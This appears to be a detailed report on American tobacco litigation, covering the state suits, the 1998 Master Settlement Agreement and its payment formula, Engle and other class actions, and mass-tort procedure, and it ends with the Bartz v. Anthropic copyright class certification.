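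The state also planned to prove causation with statistics. To use invented figures, if Medicaid had spent $100 million treating lung cancer and researchers attributed 80% of cases to smoking, the state could claim $80 million without showing which patients would have fallen ill anyway. This would have greatly weakened the companies' usual argument that a particular patient's cancer might have had another cause.

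Plaintiffs also had less trouble paying for their cases. Mississippi hired private lawyers for a share of any winnings, among them Richard Scruggs, who had grown rich from asbestos cases, and other states made similar arrangements. Around the same time, about sixty leading law firms put in $100,000 each for a nationwide class action over nicotine addiction. Their starting fund of roughly $6 million was five times what the New Jersey firms had spent on expenses for all eight of their cases. An appeals court threw out the class action in 1996, but the companies could no longer count on their opponents running out of money.

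Attorneys general could also sue with little support from the rest of their state's government. The political scientist Martha Derthick notes that voters elect them in 43 states and that many have broad power to act alone. Mississippi's governor, Kirk Fordice, went to court to stop Moore's suit and failed. By the summer of 1997, most states had sued.

### Liggett changes sides

Liggett was the smallest of the major cigarette makers, with about 2% of the market. In March 1996 it became the first to settle a health-related suit, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Agrees to Settle a Health Suit* reported. A year later it settled with 22 states and admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Admission by Liggett ‘a critical turning point’* (1997). Liggett also promised the states a quarter of its pre-tax income for 25 years and agreed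 to print "smoking is addictive" on its packs.

This hurt the other companies more than it hurt Liggett. They had relied on no company in the industry settling or accepting the science. A press report in the files of the Alaska Legislature (1997) quotes Moore as saying "Big Tobacco" would never again be able to "claim innocence with a straight face". Liggett also handed over its lawyers' notes from meetings with the other companies' lawyers, and those companies considered the notes confidential.

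Liggett had practical reasons to cooperate. It also filed a class settlement in Alabama meant to end all tobacco claims against it, including any that arose over the next 25 years. Trial Lawyers for Public Justice, a group that opposed the deal, notes that Liggett argued it had only a limited fund to pay claimants. A company with so little money could gain a lot by settling first, because one large verdict might have ruined it.

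### The Minnesota trial

Minnesota sued the cigarette makers in August 1994 together with Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a health insurer. Its lawyers concentrated on documents and obtained roughly 35 million pages. The companies withheld many other documents under attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick found that large groups of the withheld documents fell under an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. After their appeals failed, the companies had to release about 39,000 of these documents in April 1998.

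Documents from Minnesota and the other state cases showed that the companies had paid for research meant to mislead people about the dangers of smoking, adjusted the nicotine in their cigarettes, and thought of teenagers as "replacement" smokers for those who died or quit. The Minnesota trial began in January 1998, and the companies settled in May during closing arguments. The settlement required them to keep the documents open to the public, and the University of California, San Francisco now hosts them in an online archive.

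Minnesota settled before the jury reached a verdict. The released documents were more useful to other plaintiffs than a verdict would have been, because a verdict could have been overturned on appeal, while the companies could not take the documents back.

### Whether the states had a good case

No state suit ever reached a verdict, so nobody knows whether the states would have won. Rabin thought that the idea of a state having its own claim, separate from the smokers', rested on a "shaky foundation". Someone who pays an injured person's medical bills can usually recover the money only by taking over that person's claim, along with its weaknesses. Under that rule, a state would have lost whenever the smoker would have lost for choosing to smoke.

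Judges in Mississippi and Minnesota let those states' cases proceed in 1995, while the judge in West Virginia threw out most of that state's claims. In 1996 the Minnesota Supreme Court let Blue Cross sue under the state's consumer-protection and antitrust laws, but rejected its ordinary injury claim. Florida's legislature had changed the law in 1994 to let the state prove causation with statistics and to remove the assumption-of-risk defence. The companies thought it unfair to change the rules after they had sold the cigarettes, but Florida's supreme court upheld most of the changes.

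The best evidence against the states' theory came after they settled. From 1999, federal appeals courts rejected very similar suits by union health funds because the funds' losses were too indirect. Those rulings didn't bind state courts, and states had consumer-protection powers that the unions lacked. But the rulings suggest that some states would have lost at trial or on appeal.

Viscusi, who also worked as an expert for the industry in the state litigation, argued that the states hadn't lost money. Smokers cost more to treat while alive, but they die younger and so draw less in pensions and spend less time in nursing homes, which Medicaid often pays for. Viscusi estimated that smoking saved the public roughly 30 cents a pack overall, before counting cigarette taxes.

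Mississippi's lawyers answered that giving the companies credit for early deaths would be like robbing their victims' graves. Courts do sometimes reduce damages when a wrongdoer has also benefited the plaintiff, but only when they consider it fair. A company that had lied about a fatal product would have had trouble persuading them that it was.

The law professors Jon Hanson and Kyle Logue objected more broadly in 1998 that public budgets are the wrong measure because smokers themselves bear most of the cost. Engstrom and Rabin roughly estimate the value of the lives lost to smoking in the United States at more than $4.5 trillion a year, counting $9.6 million for each of 480,000 deaths. Viscusi may have been right about the budgets, but his figures are a poor guide to the harm the companies did. They are also a poor guide to what the companies would pay, since a defendant that fears a trial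 may settle even a doubtful claim.

### The federal racketeering case

In 1999 the federal government sued the main cigarette companies, at first to recover what it had spent on treating smokers. Judge Gladys Kessler dismissed those health-cost claims in 2000. The government continued under RICO, a law against racketeering that Congress wrote mainly to fight organised crime. It argued that the companies had run a joint scheme to defraud smokers and asked for $280 billion of their past profits.

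In 2005 an appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that the government could not make the companies surrender their profits. The part of RICO the government was using allows courts to "prevent and restrain" violations, for example by banning someone from an industry. The majority concluded that this covers only remedies aimed at future conduct, and that an order to surrender profits is based on past conduct. The government argued that losing the money would discourage the companies from lying again. The majority rejected this because any punishment has some deterrent effect, so accepting the argument would make the limit meaningless.

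After a nine-month trial, Kessler ruled against the companies in August 2006. *The Nation's Big Tobacco and the Historians* quotes her finding that for fifty years they had "lied, misrepresented and deceived the American public" about the effects of smoking. She found that they knew smoking causes disease and nicotine is addictive, and hid both facts. She also found that they controlled nicotine levels to keep people smoking, sold "light" cigarettes as healthier when they knew these probably weren't, marketed to teenagers while denying it, suppressed research, and destroyed documents.

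Kessler couldn't make the companies give up past profits. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", prohibited further false claims about health and ordered the companies to publish corrections. A higher court upheld most of her judgment in 2009. The companies fought over the wording of the corrections for years and didn't start running them in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

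## The 1998 tobacco settlement and how its payments are calculated

In 1997 the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay $368.5 billion for protection from lawsuits by the states and by many smokers, but the deal required a law that Congress never passed. The Master Settlement Agreement (MSA), which the companies signed in November 1998, cost them less and protected them mainly from lawsuits by the states. Their annual payments depend on how many cigarettes they sell, which allowed them to pass most of the cost on to smokers.

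### The national deal that died in Congress

The companies and a group of attorneys general announced the first deal on June 20, 1997. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation of nicotine. In return, the deal would end the state suits and class actions, rule out punitive damages for past conduct, and cap the industry's payments on smokers' individual suits at about $5 billion a year.

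An attorney general can give up a state's own claims, but only a new federal law could limit what smokers across the country may sue for. Levy (1998) called the plan "manifestly unconstitutional" in *The Tobacco Deal*. Many health groups objected that it was too lenient on the companies. A Senate bill then raised the amount the companies would pay to $516 billion and offered them less protection. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998, and the bill failed in June.

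Four states settled separately while this was going on:

| State | Date | Amount over 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mississippi | July 1997 | $3.4 billion |
| Florida | August 1997 | $11.3 billion |
| Texas | January 1998 | $15.3 billion |
| Minnesota | May 1998 | $6.1 billion |

The first three states had clauses that entitled them to better terms if a later state negotiated better ones. Minnesota's settlement triggered those clauses and brought the total to about $41 billion. These payments also continue. The Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research expected the state to receive $317.9 million for its 2025–26 financial year.

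The other 46 states signed the MSA on November 23, 1998, along with the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and four smaller territories. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard were the original signatories for the industry. The deal is usually put at $206 billion over 25 years. Adding the four earlier settlements brings the total to about $247 billion, two-thirds of what the companies had offered in 1997 for much wider protection.

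According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2020), an advocacy group, the companies wanted to keep selling cigarettes and to avoid court awards that could bankrupt them. The MSA let them keep selling cigarettes, but smokers could still sue them.

### Which claims the states gave up

R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024) reproduces the full text of the settlement. The states gave up every civil claim over past conduct connected with the sale, marketing or health effects of tobacco, including claims over harm that appears later. They gave up only monetary claims over future conduct, and only those arising from people's use of tobacco products or exposure to them. A state can therefore still ask a court to stop a misleading advertising campaign.

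The release also covers other people and bodies who sue on behalf of the general public. It doesn't cover people who seek compensation for their own injuries, so a smoker with lung cancer had the same right to sue after the MSA as before. The states also kept the right to prosecute crimes and didn't give up any claims of Native American tribes.

A state may lack the power to give up the claims of its cities and counties, so the states released those claims as far as they legally could. If a city sues anyway and wins, a company can in some circumstances deduct what it pays the city from its yearly payment to the state.

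The companies admitted nothing. The agreement records that they denied every allegation of wrongdoing.

### Marketing limits and documents

The companies accepted these limits on how they sell and promote tobacco:

- They may not target people under 18, or use cartoons such as Joe Camel in advertising or on packs.
- They had to take down billboards and advertisements on public transport and in stadiums and shopping malls. Small signs at shops are still allowed.
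- They may not pay for their brands to appear in films, television, music or video games.
- They may not sell clothing or other merchandise with a cigarette brand on it, and may hand out free samples only in places closed to minors.
- Each company may sponsor one event or series a year under a brand name, but no concerts or team sports.
- They may not lobby against certain state laws meant to keep tobacco from minors.

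The tobacco companies also agreed to close three industry bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research and their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute. The MSA bans agreements between companies to suppress research and bans material misstatements about the health effects of tobacco.

The requirement to publish documents was more useful to people still suing. Each original signatory had to put the documents it had produced in the state suits on a public website with a searchable index, and keep the site running until June 30, 2010. It also had to add documents it produced in later smoking-and-health cases, normally within 45 days. A smoker's lawyer no longer had to start from nothing, as lawyers had in the 1980s. But the companies could still withhold trade secrets and anything they claimed was confidential between lawyer and client.

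### How the yearly payment works

The companies paid five instalments up to 2003, totalling about $12.7 billion before any adjustment for sales. The main payments started in April 2000 and have no end date. An independent auditor calculates them each year in several steps.

The calculation starts with the base payment, which the agreement fixes in advance. It was $4.5 billion for 2000, rose to $8 billion by 2004, and has been $9 billion since 2018.

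The auditor then adjusts the base for inflation. Under the rule reproduced in the California Attorney General's *Tobacco Manufacturers*, the base rises each year by 3% or by the increase in consumer prices, whichever is higher. The increases compound. If prices rise by 2% in one year and 6% in the next, the first year counts as 3% and the total adjustment is 9.18%. The 3% minimum has applied in 20 of the 27 years so far, which helped raise the base by about 144% by 2026, while consumer prices rose by about 98%.

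The settlement then reduces the payment if cigarette sales have fallen. The baseline is the 475.656 billion cigarettes that the original signatories shipped in 1997. For every 1% that shipments fall below that number, the payment falls by 0.98%, so a 50% drop in shipments reduces the payment by 49%. The companies lose part of this reduction if their combined cigarette profits exceed the 1996 level, adjusted for inflation.

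The auditor then subtracts a percentage, currently about 11.07%, for the four states with separate settlements, and divides the rest among the original signatories by their share of shipments. The companies split the first instalment, of $2.4 billion, by their stock-market values instead, and Philip Morris paid 68%, or $1.6 billion, although it sold only about half of the country's cigarettes.

No company has to cover another's share, and a company that sells no cigarettes owes nothing the following year. R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson limited their liability further, to the assets and earnings of their American tobacco businesses. The states' settlement income therefore depends on the companies staying in business.

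### The April 2026 payment

The payment due in April 2026 depends on sales in 2025. The Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research's *Tobacco Settlement Payments to Florida* counts 111.3 billion cigarettes for that year. Florida's settlement defines sales slightly differently from the MSA, so a payment calculated from this count is an estimate. The estimate also leaves out the profit rule.

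| Step | Adjustment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base payment | | $9.00 billion |
| Inflation since 1999 | Multiply by 2.444 | $22.00 billion |
| Sales 76.6% below 1997 | Subtract 75.1% | $5.48 billion |
| Four earlier settlements | Subtract 11.07% | $4.88 billion |

The last possible reduction is for sales lost to companies outside the deal. The agreement measures how far the signatories' combined market share has fallen since 1997 and ignores the first two percentage points. The payment can then fall by 3% for each further point, up to a loss of 16⅔ points, after which a different rate applies. *OPM and SPM Maximum Potential NPM Adjustments* (2026), from the National Association of Attorneys General, puts the most the original signatories could deduct for 2026 at $1.70 billion. That is about 35% of the $4.88 billion, which implies that the original and later signatories together had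 lost nearly 14 percentage points of market share since 1997.

The same document lists a $334 million reduction for the later signatories. The same percentage applies to them, so before the reduction they must have owed roughly $960 million, and the combined bill must have been about $5.8 billion.

Kentucky's receipts suggest that the $5.8 billion estimate is close. The state normally gets about 1.76% of the total, and LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* (2026) reports that it received $94.4 million. That implies about $5.4 billion for all the states, 8% below the estimate. The gap is much smaller than the maximum reduction because many states have settled their disputes over the reduction and others are still contesting it.

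### What $206 billion was worth in 1998

The $206 billion is the sum of the scheduled payments up to 2025, without adjustment for inflation or falling sales. About $204.5 billion of it was for the states, and most of the rest went to a new foundation to discourage smoking.

Money due in 2025 was worth much less in 1998 than money due immediately. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the states' $204.5 billion had a present value of about $90 billion when they signed, and at 4% about $124 billion. The payments continue after 2025, and assuming they stay at the same level forever adds about $19 billion to the $90 billion figure.

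Leaving out the two adjustments was reasonable in 1998, because people expected them to roughly cancel out. Heidi Heitkamp, North Dakota's attorney general, told the state legislature in January 1999 that she had asked Philip Morris for its forecast during the negotiations. The company's controller expected American cigarette sales to fall by 30% in ten years, or about 3.5% a year, while the inflation rule would raise payments by at least 3% a year.

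Sales later fell much faster. Octus cites an average decline of 5.4% a year since 2009, and the signatories have also lost customers to companies that did not sign. Annual payments to the states peaked at $7.6 billion in 2009, according to NAAG's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21 2026* (2026), and came close to that again in 2013.

### Why smokers paid most of it

Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the settlement, about a fifth of the retail price at the time. The full yearly cost of all the state settlements, $9.4 billion before adjustments, came to about 40 cents a pack at 1997 sales. The first few payments were smaller, so the increase more than covered them.

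The companies could do this because the payments work like a tax on cigarettes. Each extra pack that an original signatory sold in 2025 added about 81 cents to the 2026 bill. All of them faced the same extra cost, so none could easily undercut the others by keeping its old price. By contrast, a fixed fine for past conduct stays the same however much the company sells. If the company was already charging the most profitable price, raising it would only lose money, so its shareholders would pay the fine.

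In an example with invented figures, a company sells 10 billion packs a year at $2 and makes 40 cents on each. It agrees to pay the states 40 cents a pack, raises its price to $2.40, and loses 8% of its sales. The states get $3.68 billion a year, but the company's profit falls only from $4 billion to $3.68 billion, because customers cover the payments through the higher price.

The economists Bulow and Klemperer (1998) made this argument about the 1997 proposal in *The Tobacco Deal*, writing that it "facilitated collusion among the companies to raise prices". They estimated that the proposed payments would cost the companies about $1 billion a year and give the government about $13 billion. They concluded that only consumers lost, although many of the lawsuits were in consumers' names. They considered the MSA equally flawed and warned that the state settlements set a dangerous example for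 other industries, where companies could use a lawsuit as cover for raising prices together.

Their estimate was a forecast for a deal that never took effect, but the price increase in November 1998 fits it well. Higher prices also lead some people to quit, so the increase alone doesn't show whether smokers were worse off overall. Snyder (2007) reports an estimate that the MSA reduced smoking by about 4%. Cutler, Gruber and Hartman (2002) valued the resulting gain in health at $65 billion through 2025, in 1999 dollars, about ten times any other effect they measured. They expected only modest savings for Medicaid, whose costs the states had sued over. They also noted that the net benefit depends on how much weight one gives to the pleasure people lose by smoking less. That weight should probably be small for people who are addicted and want to quit.

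Share prices are harder to interpret. Philip Morris shares rose from about $45 at the end of 1997 to about $54 at the end of 1998, a smaller gain than the American stock market's. They then fell to about $23 by the end of 1999, after juries awarded large sums to smokers and the federal government sued. Investors evidently didn't think the MSA had resolved the industry's legal problems. The fall doesn't show that the payments themselves hurt shareholders much, and the economist Frank Sloan and colleagues concluded in 2004 that the settlement had done the companies no major harm.

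### How the states protected the companies from competitors

A price increase of 45 cents gave new companies an opening, because a manufacturer that hadn't signed the MSA owed nothing under it and could sell for less. The signatories therefore asked the states to pass a model law, and the payment formula gave the states a strong reason to agree.

Under this law, a manufacturer must either join the MSA or pay a similar amount per cigarette into an escrow account, which holds the money in case the state later wins a claim against the manufacturer. The company gets back whatever is left after 25 years, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. A new company must therefore set aside money even if it has never misled anyone about smoking.

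A state that passes the law and enforces it diligently is exempt from the reduction for sales lost to companies outside the settlement. Its share of the reduction moves to the states that didn't enforce the law. If nearly every state enforces it, the few that don't can lose their entire payment for the year. States therefore have a strong reason to pass and enforce the law, even if their legislators object to protecting Philip Morris from competition.

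The settlement offered small companies better terms. Those that signed within about 60 days pay only on sales above their 1998 market share or 125% of their 1997 share, whichever is higher. A company with 2% of the market in 1997 could grow to 2.5% before it owed anything. About 41 companies have joined since 1998, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces $33.7 Million Payment from Ongoing Settlement*.

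These laws slowed the outsiders but didn't stop them. The maximum reduction for lost sales was $1.15 billion for sales in 2003, fell to about $700 million for 2006, and reached $2.03 billion for 2025, according to NAAG.

### What the states did with the money

The National Association of Attorneys General records $94.5 billion in settlement payments through 2013. Alabama's total has grown by 86% since then. If payments to the other states grew at the same rate, the states had together received about $175 billion by April 2026, including inflation adjustments and payments from later signatories. That figure excludes the four states with separate settlements.

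The MSA doesn't require the states to spend any of this money on health. It forbids the companies to support using it for purposes unrelated to tobacco or health, but the states can still spend it that way. New York received $582.8 million in 2025 and spent $39.2 million of state money, equal to less than 7% of that payment, on preventing tobacco use that financial year, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Actual Annual Tobacco Settlement Payments Received by the States, 1998-2025*.

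Some states sold their rights to future payments rather than wait for the money. The buyer was usually a public authority that issued bonds to raise the cash and repaid investors from each April's payment. Washington state's Tobacco Settlement Authority issued $517.9 million of bonds in 2002 (*Tobacco Settlement Asset-Backed Bonds, Series 2002*). Illinois's Railsplitter Tobacco Settlement Authority issued $671 million in 2017 (*Tobacco Settlement Revenue Bonds, Series 2017*).

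A state that sells its payments gets less money in total but passes on the risk that people will smoke less. *Riskiest Municipal Tobacco Bonds Hit by Smoking Declines* (Braun, 2025) reported that the riskiest bonds backed by these payments had lost 4.1% that year as smoking declined, while comparable bonds from other public borrowers had gained 2.6%. States that kept their payments also lose money when people smoke less. Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected the state's payment to fall from $77.0 million in 2025 to $65.2 million in 2028.

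The payments also gave the states a reason to keep the companies solvent. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a $10.1 billion verdict. The company warned that it might have to miss its next payment under the MSA, and more than thirty attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond.

### Disputes that are still running

The longest dispute is over the reduction for sales lost to companies outside the settlement. The tobacco companies say that many states didn't enforce the escrow laws diligently, which the states deny. Under the MSA, three former federal judges arbitrate, and they may have to examine each state separately for each year. Many states eventually gave up part of the disputed money to settle. The California Attorney General's *NPM Adjustment Settlement Agreement* covers sales from 2003 to 2012. In two later settlements,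 Washington state recovered more than $277 million from R.J. Reynolds and other companies and about $66 million from Philip Morris, The Seattle Medium reported.

A newer dispute concerns cities that sue on their own. Baltimore has brought an environmental lawsuit against tobacco companies over cigarette litter. The companies argued that they could deduct anything they had to pay Baltimore from what they owe Maryland. On November 2, 2026, the state announced that a Baltimore judge had rejected this argument. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Secures First-in-the-Nation Ruling Protecting Maryland’s Tobacco Settlement Funds* describes the ruling as the first of its kind. The city's suit can now go ahead. If a higher court sided with the companies, Maryland would in effect pay for any award that Baltimore won, and other states would have good reason to discourage their cities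 from suing.

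## Class actions and mass torts

The 1998 settlement ended the states' claims but left smokers free to sue. A company's risk from such claims depends partly on whether people can sue together. American courts have mostly refused to let injured people sue as a class. But in 2025 a court let authors bring a class action against Anthropic over pirated books, and within weeks the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

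### The requirements of Rule 23

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, and the result binds all of them except those who opt out. In federal court, a judge must first certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The class must be too large for everyone to join one ordinary suit (numerosity) and must share at least one question of law or fact (commonality). The named plaintiffs must also have claims typical of the class and represent the other members adequately.

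A class seeking damages usually has to pass two harder tests. The shared questions must predominate over those that affect only individual members, and a class action must be superior to other ways of resolving the dispute. If a bank charges a million customers the same unlawful $20 fee, both tests are easy to meet, because one ruling on the fee decides every claim and few customers would sue alone over $20.

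### Castano and Amchem

Smokers' claims are much harder to combine. The nationwide class action financed by about sixty law firms covered every nicotine-dependent person in the United States who had bought the companies' cigarettes since 1943, along with their families. The plaintiffs wanted compensation for addiction itself, arguing that the companies had hidden nicotine's addictiveness and manipulated nicotine levels. A federal judge in Louisiana certified the class to decide what the companies had done and whether they owed punitive damages, leaving each smoker's own injury to be considered later.

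The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that order in May 1996. *Castano v. American Tobacco Co* (1996) faults the trial judge for barely considering the differences between state laws. A smoker who knowingly took the risk gets nothing in some states and a reduced award in others, so one set of jury instructions wouldn't work for the whole country. The judge also hadn't considered how a trial would run. Fraud claims usually require proof that the plaintiff relied on the lie, and smokers had heard different things and believed them to different degrees.

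The court called addiction-as-injury an "immature tort" because no American court had ever tried such a claim. Without a record of individual trials, nobody could tell how much of each case would concern the companies' conduct. The Seventh Amendment also posed a problem, because it prevents a second jury from re-examining what a first jury has decided. A later jury dividing the blame between a smoker and a company would have to look at the company's conduct again.

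The judges also worried that certification would force companies to settle weak claims. To use invented figures, a company with a 5% chance of losing $100 billion in a single trial might sensibly pay $5 billion to avoid it, even though it would probably win. Separate trials would spread that risk over many juries.

On superiority, the court reasoned that a smoker's claim could be large enough to bring alone. This was optimistic, given that individual smokers had been losing for forty years, partly because they ran out of money. The court replied that the well-financed lawyers behind the class could learn to beat the companies in individual trials. Shares in RJR, the parent of R.J. Reynolds, rose about 7% to $33.25 after the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Court Rejects Giant Class-Action Tobacco Suit*.

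The lawyers then filed class actions state by state, which removed the problem of differing state laws but not the other problems. Kearns (1999) argued in *Decertification of Statewide Tobacco Class Actions* that courts should also reject these "son of Castano" suits, and most courts did.

In 1997 the Supreme Court took a similar view of asbestos claims in *Amchem Products v. Windsor*. Asbestos companies and plaintiffs' lawyers had agreed on a settlement, and wanted a class only to bind everyone exposed to the companies' products. The Court refused to allow the class, even though there would be no trial to manage. The members had breathed in different products for different lengths of time, and some had cancer while others weren't ill. Their interests also conflicted, since sick members wanted large payments immediately and healthy ones wanted the money to last until they needed it. *Amchem*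 would make it hard for an AI developer to settle in advance with everyone who might blame its chatbot for a mental illness.

### The Florida smokers' class

Florida's state courts let a smokers' class action go to trial. Howard Engle, a Miami Beach paediatrician, and other smokers sued the cigarette companies in 1994. The case began as a nationwide class action, but an appeals court limited the class to Florida, where it covered an estimated 700,000 people with diseases caused by addiction to cigarettes, or their survivors.

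According to FindLaw, the trial judge divided the case into three phases. The first was a year-long trial on the companies' conduct towards the class. In the second, the same jury decided the claims of three members and set punitive damages for the whole class. The remaining members were to prove their own claims in the third phase, which never took place.

The jury awarded the three smokers $12.7 million and, in July 2000, ordered the companies to pay the class $145 billion in punitive damages. That was about $207,000 per member, based on the estimated size of the class, although the jury had considered the injuries of only three. Florida's legislature had just set a $100 million cap on the bond that a company must post to appeal such an award. Without the cap, the companies might have had to file for bankruptcy before an appeals court could hear their case. In 2001, while the appeals continued,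 three of the companies promised the class a separate $710 million. Sebok (2006), in *The Florida Supreme Court's Big Tobacco Decision*, thought it unclear whether they would still have to pay it, but they eventually did.

In *Engle v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (2006), the Florida Supreme Court threw out $145 billion in punitive damages against tobacco companies because the jury had set the amount before anyone knew how many class members the companies had harmed, and because the award was large enough to cripple the companies. The court also dissolved the class because the cause of each illness and the division of blame were "highly individualized".

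But the court kept several of the first jury's findings, which makes *Engle* unusual. Former class members who sued within a year could rely on those findings without proving them again. The jury had found, among other things, that nicotine is addictive, that smoking causes a list of diseases, and that the companies had been negligent, sold defective cigarettes and concealed information about the dangers.

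About 9,300 claims, just over 1% of the estimated class, were pending when the filing period ended in January 2008. Some class members had died or didn't know about the deadline, and others presumably didn't want to sue. Multiplying the number of injured people by an average award can therefore greatly overestimate mass liability.

Each plaintiff still had to prove addiction and a resulting illness, and juries divided the blame. In *Philip Morris USA, Inc. v. Douglas* (Florida Second District Court of Appeal, 2012), the jury had put 50% of the blame on the late Mrs Douglas, 27% on Liggett, 18% on Philip Morris and 5% on R.J. Reynolds. If the award followed those shares, Philip Morris would owe $180,000 of $1 million in damages. The jury also found that she hadn't relied on the companies' concealment, so the *Engle* finding on concealment didn't help her husband.

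The companies reasonably objected that the old findings were too vague to bind them. The first jury had found the cigarettes defective without specifying the defect, so a later jury could hold a company liable for a defect that had nothing to do with the plaintiff's brand. The Florida Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. Douglas* (2013), treating the findings as applying to all of the companies' cigarettes. The Eleventh Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court that covers Florida, also let plaintiffs use the findings on negligence and defective products.

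Philip Morris alone has since faced well over 100 verdicts in these cases. Plaintiffs won more than half of them, compared with only 39% of the company's other tobacco trials since 1999. The binding findings probably explain part of the difference, though plaintiffs' lawyers in Florida may also have chosen stronger cases to try first. In 2015 the three largest companies settled roughly 400 federal cases for $100 million, or about $250,000 per case.

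Philip Morris has paid about $1.1 billion in judgments and settlements since 2004. This is a substantial sum, but much smaller than the company's share of the original $145 billion award, which was about $74 billion.

### Limits on punitive damages

The Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made another award like the one in *Engle* very unlikely to survive an appeal. State Farm, a car insurer, had refused to settle a claim against a customer, Curtis Campbell, which exposed him to a judgment far above his policy limit. A Utah court awarded the Campbells $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award and wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. When the compensation is substantial, punitive damages of about the same amount may be the most a court can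 allow. The Court also barred Utah from punishing State Farm for unrelated practices in other states.

In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the widow of Jesse Williams, an Oregon smoker, had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the case, but may consider the danger to others when deciding how reprehensible the company's conduct was. That distinction is hard for jurors to apply. Oregon's courts upheld the award again on other grounds, and Philip Morris had to pay, although the punitive damages were about 97 times the compensation.

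The limits have had more effect in other cases. In 2014 a Florida jury in an *Engle* successor case awarded a smoker's widow $23.6 billion in punitive damages against R.J. Reynolds. The trial judge cut that to about $17 million, the same amount as the compensatory damages, and an appeals court later ordered a new trial.

A company can owe punitive damages many times over, because each plaintiff can ask for them. If 1,000 families each won $5 million in compensation and an equal punitive award, the punitive awards would total $5 billion. At nine times the compensation, they would total $45 billion. The number of strong individual claims therefore matters more to investors than the largest verdict in the news.

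### How courts manage thousands of separate claims

When injured people can't form a class, they usually end up in a mass tort. Each person has their own lawsuit, but courts handle the suits together for as long as possible. In federal court, this happens through multidistrict litigation (MDL). A panel of seven judges can send similar cases from around the country to one judge, who manages the exchange of evidence and rules on shared questions, such as whether the plaintiffs' scientific experts may testify. A ruling that excludes those experts can end thousands of cases at once. The remaining cases are supposed to go back to their original courts for trial, but most settle first.

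The judge often holds a few bellwether trials to help both sides estimate what the other claims are worth. The results bind only the parties to those trials. In the litigation over 3M's military earplugs, service members won 10 of 16 such trials, and one jury awarded two of them $110 million. 3M agreed in 2023 to pay about $6 billion to settle with roughly 250,000 claimants, an average of about $24,000 each. Bellwether verdicts can be poor guides to the value of the average claim, because lawyers try to get their strongest cases heard and many of the other claims are weak.

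These settlements usually divide a fixed fund with a points grid. The figures in this example are invented, for a $600 million fund:

| Injury | Claimants | Points each | Payment each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death by suicide | 200 | 100 | $1 million |
| Hospital treatment for psychosis | 1,000 | 30 | $300,000 |
| Less serious distress | 5,000 | 2 | $20,000 |

There are 60,000 points, so each is worth $10,000. The grid can also deduct points for other possible causes. If a previous suicide attempt reduced a claim's points by 30%, the family's payment would fall to about $700,000. An administrator can apply such a grid much faster than a jury could decide the case, but the family never gets a full hearing on what caused the death.

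A mass settlement binds only the people who accept it, so companies reserve the right to withdraw if too few do. When Merck offered $4.85 billion in 2007 to people who blamed its painkiller Vioxx for heart attacks and strokes, it required at least 85% of eligible claimants to take part. Merck had won most of the trials by then but was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on its defence.

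### Attempts to use bankruptcy

Some companies have tried to end mass torts through bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing pauses the lawsuits against the company, and the court can approve a plan that sends present and future claimants to a trust. A majority of claimants can impose the plan on those who would rather go to trial, which isn't possible in an ordinary mass settlement.

Solvent companies have sought the same protection without putting their whole business into bankruptcy. Johnson & Johnson used a Texas law to split a subsidiary in two, so that one of the new companies held the talc claims and could file for bankruptcy alone. In 2023 an appeals court dismissed that filing because the new company could call on tens of billions of dollars from its parent and so wasn't in financial distress. A few months later, a judge dismissed the bankruptcy of 3M's earplug subsidiary for similar reasons.

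The Supreme Court closed off another option in 2024, when it ruled that a bankruptcy plan can't protect people who haven't filed for bankruptcy from claimants who don't consent. The case concerned the Sackler family, which owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. A law passed for asbestos cases allows some protection of this kind, but Congress has enacted nothing similar for software. A developer with as much cash as Anthropic would probably have to settle or go to trial.

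### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025).

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), an Anthropic co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from a pirate collection called Books3 in early 2021. Anthropic then used file-sharing software to copy about five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen) and, in July 2022, about two million more from Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It meant to keep all of these copies "forever".

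Alsup certified a class for the LibGen and PiLiMi books on July 17, 2025, calling it "the classic case for certification". Anthropic had copied all the books in the same way and for the same reasons, so one jury could judge its intent for the whole class. Federal copyright law governed every claim, which avoided the problem of differing state laws in *Castano*. The authors also didn't have to prove that they had relied on the defendant's statements or suffered a medical injury, as smokers often did in tobacco suits.

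Anthropic argued that nobody could reliably identify the books it had copied and their owners. But it had also downloaded the pirate libraries' catalogues, which listed titles, authors, publishers, ISBNs and a digital fingerprint of each file. Its own expert's evidence suggested an error rate below 1%. Authors and publishers could settle competing claims afterwards, since they already do business together.

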